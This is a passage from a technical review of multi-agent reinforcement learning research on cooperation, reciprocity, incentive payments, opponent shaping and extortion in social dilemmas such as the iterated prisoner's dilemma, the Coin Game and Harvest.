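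The second explanation is plausible because an agent at 75° sometimes has an incentive to take more for itself, whereas an agent at 90° never does. The agent at 75° gets the most internal reward when the others earn about 3.7 times as much as it does, so if they earn more than that, it gains by taking more. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles went with a higher median reward only in HarvestPatch, and mainly where the average angle was high.

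The researchers also examined one successful mixed population in each game. In Cleanup, agents with higher angles cleaned more and left for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept farther away from other agents. The preferences clearly affected behaviour, but these comparisons don't show whether a generous agent treats a greedy neighbour differently from a restrained one.

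This design does not select for generosity, so the preferences last only as long as the designer keeps them in the reward. Selection on individual payoffs would probably work against them. Agents with higher angles tended to earn less relative to the others, so they would leave fewer copies in a scheme like the one Wang and colleagues used with random matching.

Agents with diverse preferences may be more useful as training partners for another agent. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that mixed preferences produce varied behaviour in several kinds of dilemma. An agent that learned a best response to this varied behaviour did better with unfamiliar partners in some situations.

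### Not knowing who is a friend

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) changes the agents' preferences in every episode and partly hides them. At the start of an episode, the program divides the agents into random groups and makes each agent's reward a random mixture of its own payoff and those of the others in its group. The agents see only noisy estimates of these mixtures, along with how noisy each estimate is. The noise differs between agents, so one agent may know that it shares rewards with a second agent, while the second has almost no idea.

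This gives an uninformed agent a reason to watch its partner. The payoffs in Baker's prisoner's dilemma are 4 for exploiting, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −2 for being exploited, so cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. In the two-player game, the players share rewards in half the episodes. When they do, the two payoffs count equally on average, and cooperating for one round raises the agent's reward by (−2 + 4)/2 = 1. When they don't, cooperating lowers it by 2. An agent with no information expects to lose 0.5 by cooperating, so it should defect.

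Now suppose the two players' mixtures are drawn separately, and the partner is fully informed and considers only the current round. The partner cooperates in three quarters of the episodes with shared rewards, when its own mixture gives the other player enough weight, and never in episodes without shared rewards. If it cooperates, the uninformed agent can infer that they share rewards and expects to gain 1 by cooperating as well. If it defects, the probability of shared rewards falls to 20%, and cooperating would lose 1.4 on average. The uninformed agent therefore does best to copy its partner, much as tit-for-tat does.

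After training, Baker set every agent's reward back to its own payoff, removed the noise and had the agents play ten rounds of the ordinary game. Agents trained only on their own payoffs had learned to defect. Those trained with random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Baker therefore found conditional cooperation using three of the five partners described at the start.

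The strength of the reciprocity is less clear. In one comparison of training conditions, Baker counted an agent as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the permanent defector than against the permanent cooperator, whereas tit-for-tat would defect nine more times in ten rounds.

The effects of changing the training support Baker's explanation. When both agents received the same noisy estimates, neither could learn anything from the other's behaviour, and they ended up always defecting. When the estimates differed but were equally noisy, the agents cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Testing them only in self-play would have missed this problem. Reciprocity was also much more stable when the agents sometimes trained with older versions of each other, which gave them more varied partners.

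In a three-player version, two players at a time played the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. Baker kept a trained agent out of the game until the last round, then paired it with a player it had only observed, which either always cooperated or always defected. The agent usually cooperated with the cooperator and defected against the defector. Agents trained on their own payoffs, or with shared rewards but no noise, never learned to do this.

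A harder test required the agent to track two reputations. It played a few rounds with another trained agent, watched that agent play a permanent defector, and then played both. It cooperated more with the trained agent than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from perfectly. More training with older versions improved this considerably.

The same training also led agents to form teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, five players each choose a partner or sit out. Two players who choose each other get 2 each, while a player whose choice is not returned gets −2 and the player it chose gets 1. Selfish learners formed no teams, while agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that often lasted for the whole episode. In Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for two of its three agents, two tended to keep the third away from the food. With enough noise in training, a single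 agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Loyalty to an ally in this game accompanied attacks on an outsider, so it is poor evidence of general concern for others.

Only Baker's experiment removed the source of the cooperation and then tested the agents. They still reciprocated without shared rewards or uncertainty, but the tests did not include further training on the agents' own payoffs. Such training would not necessarily destroy the reciprocity at once. Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold for this game is 2/4, so cooperation should remain the better choice while the partner's responsiveness is above one half. However, a learner facing a reciprocator has little reason to remain one itself, and two such learners might slowly lose the ability to resist a defector.

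In Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with random preferences also earned high group rewards, but the noise made no difference. Baker did not report how these agents responded to a defector, so the evidence for reciprocity comes mainly from the prisoner's dilemma.

### Paying a partner to cooperate

Agents can also change each other's rewards during learning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second network that sets how much reward to give the others for their actions. This network learns by estimating how a reward will change the recipient's next policy and whether that change will increase the giver's own reward from the game. An agent can therefore learn to reward others without any concern for them.

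Two agents that could reward each other learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that what an agent gives does not come out of its own reward. The prisoner's dilemma experiment deducted nothing for giving, and the training objective in Cleanup deducted only a ten-thousandth of the amount given.

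Yang and colleagues did not test what happens when payments stop, but their equations for the prisoner's dilemma imply that a recipient that keeps learning goes back to defecting. In their version, defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating. The recipient's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to the payment for cooperating, minus the payment for defecting, minus 1. Without payments, that sum is −1, so the probability falls.

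Payments of a fixed size have another weakness, which is that they stop working if the game's rewards grow. In MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, a token worth 1 is just enough to support cooperation with Axelrod's payoffs. If every payoff is ten times larger, the token has to be worth 10. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, therefore tied the payments to differences between the agents' rewards. Their method, DRIVE, works as follows:

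1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest reply that it has sent from its own.

If a player with 5 points has been exploiting a partner whose average is 0, the reply is −5, which lowers the defector's training reward to 0 and raises the cooperator's to 5. For a single defection against a partner that has long averaged 3, the reply is only about −2, which leaves the defector with about 3, the same as for cooperating. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the replies by ten, so the incentive stays proportional to the rewards.

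Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four players, and Harvest with twelve, with 20 runs of each. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in both versions of the Coin Game and in Harvest, where MATE was slightly ahead. They then made the rewards rise steadily, rise in steps, shrink or oscillate during training. DRIVE was hardly affected when the rewards rose or shrank. When they oscillated, its cooperation dipped as the rewards came close to zero and then recovered. MATE deteriorated in nearly every case, sometimes falling below naive learners, and the method of Yang and colleagues maintained its performance only in the four-player Coin Game.

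DRIVE encourages unconditional cooperation by making cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. When a defector repeatedly exploits a cooperator, the cooperator receives a training reward of 5, the highest in the game, although its actual payoff is 0. The method relies on the exchange of messages to deter defection.

This deterrence works only if the defector reports its reward honestly. A defector that never reports keeps its 5 points, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish it. In a larger group, a defector that does report is penalised as long as one neighbour replies truthfully. If all messages stop, the agents are ordinary selfish learners again and can return to mutual defection. The researchers analysed these cases only in theory, and the agents in their experiments always followed the protocol. An agent trained this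 way would probably keep cooperating for some time after the messages stopped, but its training would have given it no reason to retaliate against a partner that exploited it.

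## Learning rules that take a partner's next update into account

The agents that Yang and colleagues trained gave their partners rewards to change what the partners learned. An agent can also influence a partner's learning without giving rewards, because a partner that learns from its own payoff will cooperate more if cooperating with this agent raises that payoff. Opponent shaping means acting to steer how a partner learns, to one's own later advantage. Its first form was LOLA, a learning rule that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A LOLA agent's only reward is its own payoff, and its designer writes no rule for detecting or punishing defection.

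### The extra term

Let θ₁ stand for the agent's policy parameters (the weights, if the policy is a neural network) and θ₂ for the partner's. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect when the two policies meet, and V₂ is the partner's. A naive learner repeatedly takes the step

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which a small change in θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and δ is the step size. The step treats θ₂ as fixed.

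A LOLA agent evaluates its policy against the partner as it will be after the partner's next step. It assumes that the partner is a naive learner, whose step will be Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), and it tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the partner's step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The added part is the change in the partner's policy multiplied by the effect of that change on the agent's reward. The agent can alter Δθ₂ because the partner's gradient depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues differentiate through this dependence and ignore the effect of θ₁ on ∇₂V₁, which leads to the LOLA update:

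θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The extra term is the product of two factors. The first is how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy, and the second is how strongly the agent's own behaviour can steer the partner's learning towards that change. In a social dilemma, the term favours behaviour that makes cooperation more rewarding for the partner.

For example, an agent might play the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Wolfe and Plotkin's p and q are its probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected, and both start at 0.5. The partner cooperates half the time whatever the agent does. If we ignore discounting, a naive learner lowers p and q at the same rate, 0.5.

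The LOLA term adds 4η to the rate for p and subtracts 4η from the rate for q. The 4 is the product of two factors of 2. One is how much the agent gains when the partner cooperates more, and the other is how much raising p or lowering q increases the partner's return from cooperating. With η at 0.25, p rises at a rate of 0.5 and q falls at a rate of 1.5, so the agent moves towards tit-for-tat. With η below 1/8, p still falls.

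The extra term does not favor unconditional cooperation. Raising p and q equally doesn't change the partner's incentive, so their contributions to the term cancel, and the only remaining effect is the payoff the agent loses by cooperating more.

### LOLA with naive learners and with itself

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs of this donation game, each reduced by 2. Each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96.

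| Pair | Reward per round |
|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.99 each |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.28 for LOLA, −1.54 for the naive learner |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 each |
| LOLA and an agent that anticipates a LOLA step | −1.14 for LOLA, −1.17 for the other |

Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit-for-tat. They cooperated at the start and after mutual cooperation, returned to cooperation after exploiting the partner, and defected after being exploited. When the agents estimated their gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs still earned an average reward of −1.17, compared with −1.98 for naive pairs.

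In the mixed pair, both players did better than they would have under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent took about 61% of the gain. Tit-for-tat never earns more than its partner, since it never defects first, so the LOLA agent must have used a less even-handed strategy in at least some of these games. The result looks like mild extortion, although it is impossible to tell from the rewards alone how the LOLA agent got ahead.

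A naive learner facing a LOLA agent would do better by switching to LOLA too. Anticipating a LOLA agent's learning update brought no further advantage. In a tournament against several older learning algorithms, including Q-learning, LOLA had the highest average reward in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the Coin Game, Foerster and colleagues compared pairs of LOLA agents with pairs of naive learners but did not pair a LOLA agent with a naive learner. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour. These figures may be unreliable. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that the original program always settled ties in favour of the red player, and they consider the original results irreproducible for this reason.

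### What LOLA assumes about the partner

LOLA's update requires the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which a real partner would seldom reveal. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the partner's policy from its observed moves. In the Coin Game, the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour then dropped to about 60%, compared with 50% for picking up coins at random. Later methods relax the requirement, but Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that LOLA and its main successors all need information about the partner at every update.

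Another difficulty arises when both players use LOLA, because each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call such agents "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. In the game of Chicken, two agents that used LOLA's first-order expansion crashed into each other, the worst outcome for both. Agents that instead evaluated the partner's step exactly swerved when the assumed step was large.

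An obvious fix is for each agent to assume that its partner also uses LOLA, then that the partner assumes the same, and so on. The resulting updates may never converge. In a simple game that Willi and colleagues analyse, with both parameters at zero and a step size of 1, a naive learner would change its parameter by 2. An agent that anticipates this changes its own by 6, an agent that anticipates 6 changes its own by 14, and the next by 30.

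COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, avoids the regress by looking for two steps that are consistent with each other. It trains a neural network for each player to produce that player's step, and penalises the networks for any difference between a player's step and the step that would be right given the other player's. In the prisoner's dilemma, every method that Willi and colleagues tried ended in defection when the assumed step size was 0.03, as the donation-game example would suggest. At a step size of 1, COLA earned close to the maximum with a noisy policy that resembled tit-for-tat.

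COLA also did well in a game where one player offers an even or an uneven split of $10 and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. With a large assumed step, it was the only method that reliably led to the even split. But Willi and colleagues proved that consistency does not remove the arrogance, since even two perfectly consistent agents can move away from outcomes where ordinary learners would have stayed. COLA also still needs the partner's parameters, payoffs and gradients.

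### The same policy, a different lesson

LOLA's update also depends on how the designer describes the policy. In the donation-game example, the agent could store q and the difference r = p − q, instead of p and q, without changing its behaviour. With η still at 0.25, the update then lowers q at a rate of 1 and raises r at a rate of 0.5. Their sum, p, therefore falls at a rate of 0.5, which means the agent is learning to stop returning cooperation. In the original description, p rose at that rate, so the agent was learning to return it.

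Zhao and colleagues found that, in the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA reliably learned tit-for-tat when each policy was a table of probabilities, but often ended in permanent defection when the policy was a neural network. Their alternative, POLA (proximal LOLA), limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update instead of how much its parameters can change. The agent looks for the policy that maximises its return after the partner's next update, minus a penalty for how much its action probabilities differ from the old ones. It assumes that the partner updates in the same way.

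The exact form of this update does not depend on how the policy is described, but it is usually too hard to compute, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. Their version for larger games took 200 small steps per update and simulated new games for each step.

The table shows the probability that agents with a one-round memory cooperate, averaged over 20 runs. The payoffs are equivalent to those Foerster and colleagues used.

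| Agent | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner, table | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| POLA, table | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

Neural-network agents trained with POLA forgave nearly half of the defections that ended a period of cooperation, but hardly ever resumed cooperating once both players had defected.

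Zhao and colleagues also trained networks that could remember the whole game. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the Coin Game they scored close to the maximum for a cooperating pair. Against a program that always defects, they defected with high probability in the prisoner's dilemma and scored close to 0 in the Coin Game, which is about the best possible score there. They did nearly as well when they had to infer the partner's policy from its moves.

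These results are good evidence that agents rewarded only for their own payoff can learn to cooperate conditionally if they also model how their partner learns. Nobody told the agents when to retaliate. Naive learners with the same payoffs and memory ended up defecting, so predicting the partner's next update must have made the difference.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape a partner without simulating its next step. Their method works with advantages. The advantage of an action is the reward an agent can expect after taking it, minus the reward it could expect on average in that situation. Standard algorithms such as PPO make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment does the same with a modified advantage:

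A*ₜ = A₁,ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁,ₖ) A₂,ₜ

A₁,ₜ is the agent's advantage at step t, and A₂,ₜ is the partner's. The brackets contain the sum of the agent's advantages at all earlier steps k, with more weight on recent ones. β is the weight on the whole added term.

The formula follows from the assumption that the partner takes an action more often the more reward it expects afterwards. An agent can therefore encourage a partner's action by making the following steps better for the partner, or discourage it by making them worse. This means the agent should help the partner if things have recently gone well for the agent, and harm the partner if they have gone badly. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a simplifying assumption about the policies, LOLA's extra term also consists of products of the two players' advantages.

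Duque and colleagues used a β of 0.3 and a γ of 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, and the agent's advantages were 2 in the last round and 1 in the round before. The sum in brackets is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61, and the added term is 0.3 × 0.9 × 2.61 × 2, or about 1.41.

| Recent advantages | Own advantage of cooperating | Added term | Modified advantage |
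|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | −1 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 0, then 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1, then −2 | −1 | −1.41 | −2.41 |

After gains, training makes cooperation more likely, even though cooperating lowers the agent's own reward. After losses, it makes cooperation less likely than selfish learning would. The update rule therefore builds in reciprocity, much as Eccles and colleagues did through the reward, but Duque and colleagues derived their rule from the agent's own long-run interest, without adding a preference for fairness.

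The formula has some limits. It changes only how the agent learns, so the finished policy still needs memory to reciprocate. Training requires an estimate of the partner's advantages, and therefore of its rewards. In larger groups, the formula multiplies the agent's past gains or losses by the sum of everyone else's advantages, so harm done by one player turns the update against all the others. Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term vanishes at an equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the method can keep learners from drifting into it but does not push them to leave once they have settled there.

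### Coins, negotiations and apples

In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment produced policies resembling tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues then ran leagues in which trained agents played each other and several fixed strategies. In a version of the Coin Game with a penalty of 3 for a lost coin, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a partner that always cooperates, and a partner that always defects could not exploit them. The agents' results were similar to those of LOQA, an earlier shaping method based on the partner's Q-values.

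In the negotiation game, two players each propose how much they want, up to 5, of items that are worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. A player receives its proposal times its value for the item, divided by the larger of 5 and the sum of the two proposals. A cooperator proposes 5 for items it values highly and 1 for the rest, while a defector always proposes 5.

For two items, one of each kind, the formula gives two cooperators about 4.3 each and two defectors 3 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets about 2.7 and the defector about 4.7. PPO learners bid high for everything. PPO learners trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other but did not retaliate when selfish learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always defected. Training was unstable, and Duque and colleagues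 tested the agents from the point in training where returns were highest, so the results show the method's best performance more than its typical performance.

The hardest test was Commons Harvest, where five copies of a trained agent shared the apples with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained at length to exploit others scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. Duque and colleagues selected the best of ten training runs.

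The winning policy does not look much like reciprocity. Its agents each guarded a bush, ate from it with moderate restraint and zapped anyone who came near. The behaviour depended on β:

| β | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ate apples as fast as possible |
| 1 | Guarded a bush and zapped any agent that approached |
| 2 | Moved between bushes and left some apples on each |

The agents trained with a β of 2 earned the most as a group, but they did badly when tested with greedy agents, which could exploit them. A stronger reciprocal term in the update thus led to a policy with less protection against exploitation. The high score at a β of 1 is evidence that the agents could defend a shared resource, but it doesn't show that they could tell cooperators from defectors, since zapping every visitor would also protect the resource.

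### Companies and climate risk

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors. Over 100 years, companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Climate events destroy part of every company's capital, so each company benefits when the others pay to reduce the risk.

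The researchers found that the original simulation was not much of a dilemma. Investors rewarded almost entirely for supporting climate spending reached about the same total wealth as selfish ones. A dilemma arises only when climate spending has enough effect to be worthwhile for the group, but not so much that a company profits from paying for it alone. The researchers multiplied the effect of the spending by 70 to reach this range.

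In the adjusted game, Advantage Alignment agents reached the highest total wealth and brought climate risk down to the lowest level the simulation allows. They also spent less on reducing it than any of the PPO agents. The selfish learners spent more, even though one would expect selfish companies to spend too little in this kind of dilemma. The Advantage Alignment agents spent when climate risk was rising and shared the cost, while the PPO agents spent erratically throughout. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better timing and coordination, and less from resisting the temptation to free-ride.

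PPO agents trained on the sum of all rewards also failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment kept finding it in larger groups. The researchers say the PPO agents failed because a summed reward is hard to learn from, and Xu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for Cleanup.

They give a second reason why Advantage Alignment leads to cooperation. Early in training, the agents' estimates of future reward lag behind their improving policies, so results tend to be better than expected and the sum of past advantages tends to be positive. If that sum averages b, the formula in effect adds the other players' advantages with a weight of βγb. In this experiment βγ was 0.18, so the weight would be 0.18 if b were 1. If b were about 5.6, the weight would be about 1, which amounts to training on the sum of everyone's rewards.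 The effect fades as the estimates catch up with the policies.

For a while, then, the agents learn as if they were mildly prosocial, whatever their partners do. This may also explain part of the cooperation in the other experiments. In the investment game, the networks had no memory, so they could respond to another company's past conduct only through its effects on the current state of the economy. The researchers trained copies of the same networks together and did not pair them with fixed cooperators or defectors, so the results do not show whether the networks were reciprocating or would have cooperated regardless of what their partners did.

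### Partners that always cooperate

A method for steering other learners could easily produce agents that exploit partners that don't retaliate, but most of these experiments did not include a partner that always cooperates. Foerster and colleagues paired LOLA only with other learners, Willi and colleagues examined COLA in self-play, and Zhao and colleagues included a partner that always defects but not one that always cooperates.

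The one-round policies in the table from Zhao and colleagues partly show how these agents would treat a partner that always cooperates. With such a partner, the previous round can only have been mutual cooperation or the agent exploiting the partner. A LOLA agent with a table of probabilities cooperates after both. A POLA agent with a neural network cooperates with probability 0.99 after the first and 0.85 after the second, so it cooperates in about 99% of rounds. Unlike agents that play win-stay, lose-shift, these agents would not exploit a pure cooperator for long.

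This holds only while learning is switched off. In the donation-game example, suppose the agent already plays tit-for-tat and the partner always cooperates. Returning one unit less cooperation would save the agent 1, but the LOLA term counts 2η against doing so. With η at 0.25, the agent gradually learns to exploit its partner. With η above 0.5, it keeps cooperating, but only because its learning rule wrongly assumes that the partner will learn from a defection.

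Advantage Alignment has the most direct test of how agents treat a pure cooperator, and its agents cooperated with one in the Coin Game. The negotiation league also included a pure cooperator, but Duque and colleagues draw conclusions there about self-play and the permanent defector. The test partners in Commons Harvest were exploiters.

Even in the Coin Game, it is somewhat unclear why the agents left the pure cooperator's coins alone. They had trained with current and earlier versions of themselves, many of which would have retaliated against a theft. The agents may therefore have held back out of caution, as a selfish agent would with a partner that might be a grim reciprocator.

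## Agents trained to influence a partner over many rounds of learning

LOLA usually anticipates only its partner's next update. But a partner may make hundreds of updates during training, and an agent could gain by giving up some reward early so that the partner learns behavior that earns the agent more later. In experiments, many agents trained over this longer horizon cooperate with each other. When paired with naive learners, the same agents, or agents trained in almost the same way, take most of the gains and sometimes leave the learners worse off than mutual defection would.

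### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a claim to an unfair share of the rewards. The player chooses a strategy that fixes the relation between the two players' long-run average scores. With Axelrod's payoffs, the relation is

own score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

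Each player gets a payoff of 1 from mutual defection, so under the equation the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is χ times the partner's. When χ = 1 the gains are equal, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that keeps them equal.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, gives the general formula for these extortion strategies, which respond only to the previous round. For χ = 3, one of them cooperates with probability 9/13 after mutual cooperation and 7/13 after it defected and its partner cooperated, and otherwise defects. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner switches from cooperation to defection with probability 4/13 and back with probability 7/13, so it cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds in the long run. Its average score is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and the partner's is (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91.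 Compared with mutual defection, the extortioner gains 2.73 and the partner gains 0.91, a ratio of 3.

| How often the partner cooperates | Extortioner's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The partner earns more by cooperating more, so a naive learner gradually increases its cooperation, even though each step raises the extortioner's score by three times as much as its own. Press and Dyson point out that giving in to extortion is the best response for a partner that evolves to raise its own score.

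An extortioner does badly against a partner that doesn't accept a smaller gain. If both players use χ = 3, each player's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. In practice, both players eventually defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again, and each averages 1. The extortioner also averages 1 against tit-for-tat, which makes the two players' gains equal. Training agents to extort can still end in cooperation, which is surprising given these low payoffs.

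### A partner's learning as the environment

Press and Dyson found extortion mathematically. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained an agent called M-FOS that found it by trial and error. The training treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game:

1. The agent chooses a policy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, consisting of five probabilities of cooperating.
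2. The two players play an episode with their current policies, and the agent receives its own payoff.
3. The partner updates its policy with whatever learning rule it uses.
4. The agent sees both players' latest policies and chooses its next one.

After 100 episodes, M-FOS uses a standard algorithm to adjust the network that chooses the agent's policies, to raise the agent's total payoff over all 100. Because M-FOS learns from the resulting payoffs, it doesn't have to calculate how its partner will learn, as LOLA does. The payoffs were those Foerster and colleagues used for LOLA, with −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting and −3 for being exploited.

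| Pair | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |

The naive learner scored worse against M-FOS than it would have under mutual defection. A fixed extortioner could not keep a partner's score that low for long, because the partner can always get at least −2 by defecting. M-FOS did so by changing its policy as the partner learned. It played tit-for-tat until the partner cooperated fairly reliably, then switched back and forth between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. Because the naive learner changes its policy only a little after each episode, it was always adjusting to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped.

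Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a partner without this weakness, which received M-FOS's next policy in advance and played a near-perfect reply. M-FOS then settled on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71 per round. If the partner always cooperated, this score would mean M-FOS cooperated in 71% of rounds and gained about three times as much as its partner.

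The result against LOLA is less clear because it depended on the training algorithm. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm and with PPO, and reported the better score for each pairing. The genetic algorithm found the exploiting strategy shown in the table, while PPO ended close to mutual cooperation, with scores of −1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA. Both versions had the same objective, so M-FOS probably cooperated with LOLA under PPO only because it failed to find the more profitable strategy.

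In Chicken, the outcome depended on which agent first committed to driving straight. After a single update, LOLA tended to drive straight, and M-FOS swerved, earning −0.94 while LOLA earned 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its first policy, instead of starting from a random one, M-FOS earned 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

Two M-FOS agents that train together from the start are two selfish learners, each choosing whole policies instead of single moves. To keep them from defecting, as selfish learners usually do, Lu and colleagues first paired each agent with naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The agents learned policies close to tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the two kinds of training as separate algorithms, one that commonly leads to exploitation and one that leads to reciprocity. The table therefore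 doesn't show that a single M-FOS agent would both exploit and reciprocate.

### Shaping in larger games

In games too large for a table of probabilities, M-FOS needs one network to guide the policy and another to play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) replaced both with SHAPER, a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next while the partner learns. SHAPER was trained only with naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above, it earned −0.1 a round and its partner −2.8, close to the most one-sided result possible.

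One test of SHAPER comes close to pairing it with a partner that always cooperates. Its partner, a naive learner, stopped learning after two episodes, and SHAPER received no signal that this had happened. If the partner had stopped as a defector, SHAPER moved to mutual defection, and if it had stopped as a cooperator, SHAPER exploited it. A simpler agent without memory of earlier episodes did not adapt. SHAPER had therefore been cooperating to influence what its partner learned, and cooperation gained it nothing once the partner could no longer learn.

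The Coin Game gave similar scores but was a poor test. A well-trained shaper could reach every coin before a beginner did, which kept the beginner from learning anything. The current state of the game also partly reveals past moves. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, one of the players has almost certainly just taken a coin that wasn't its own. An agent without memory could use such clues, and it exploited naive learners about as well as SHAPER did. At least for a grid this small, this qualifies Lerer and Peysakhovich's point that the current image doesn't show what a partner did earlier.

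Khan and colleagues therefore added a game from the *Melting Pot* suite, in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they meet. The mix of coins that a player holds determines how likely it is to cooperate in the encounter. Here the shapers did not exploit their partners in the same way:

| Agent trained with naive learners | Its reward per episode | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
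| SHAPER | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| M-FOS | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| Another naive learner | 5.6 | 5.6 |

SHAPER picked up almost all the coins early in the partner's training, especially the defect coins. This left the partner with mostly cooperate coins, and it learned to prefer them after earning some reward with them. SHAPER thus influenced its partner by limiting what it could try, rather than through reward and retaliation. Both players earned about four times as much as two naive learners did. SHAPER was trained only to increase its own reward, so the even split seems to come from the game, where an agent can't earn anything until its partner is also ready to interact.

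### Extortioners that learn from each other

Meulemans and colleagues wanted to explain why agents trained to shape others sometimes cooperate. They used the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each player 0. Each policy was a table of five probabilities, which let the researchers calculate every expected payoff exactly.

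An agent trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even if it began by always defecting, and its policies closely fitted Press and Dyson's formula for extortion. When two agents trained in this way were then trained further against each other, both became cooperative.

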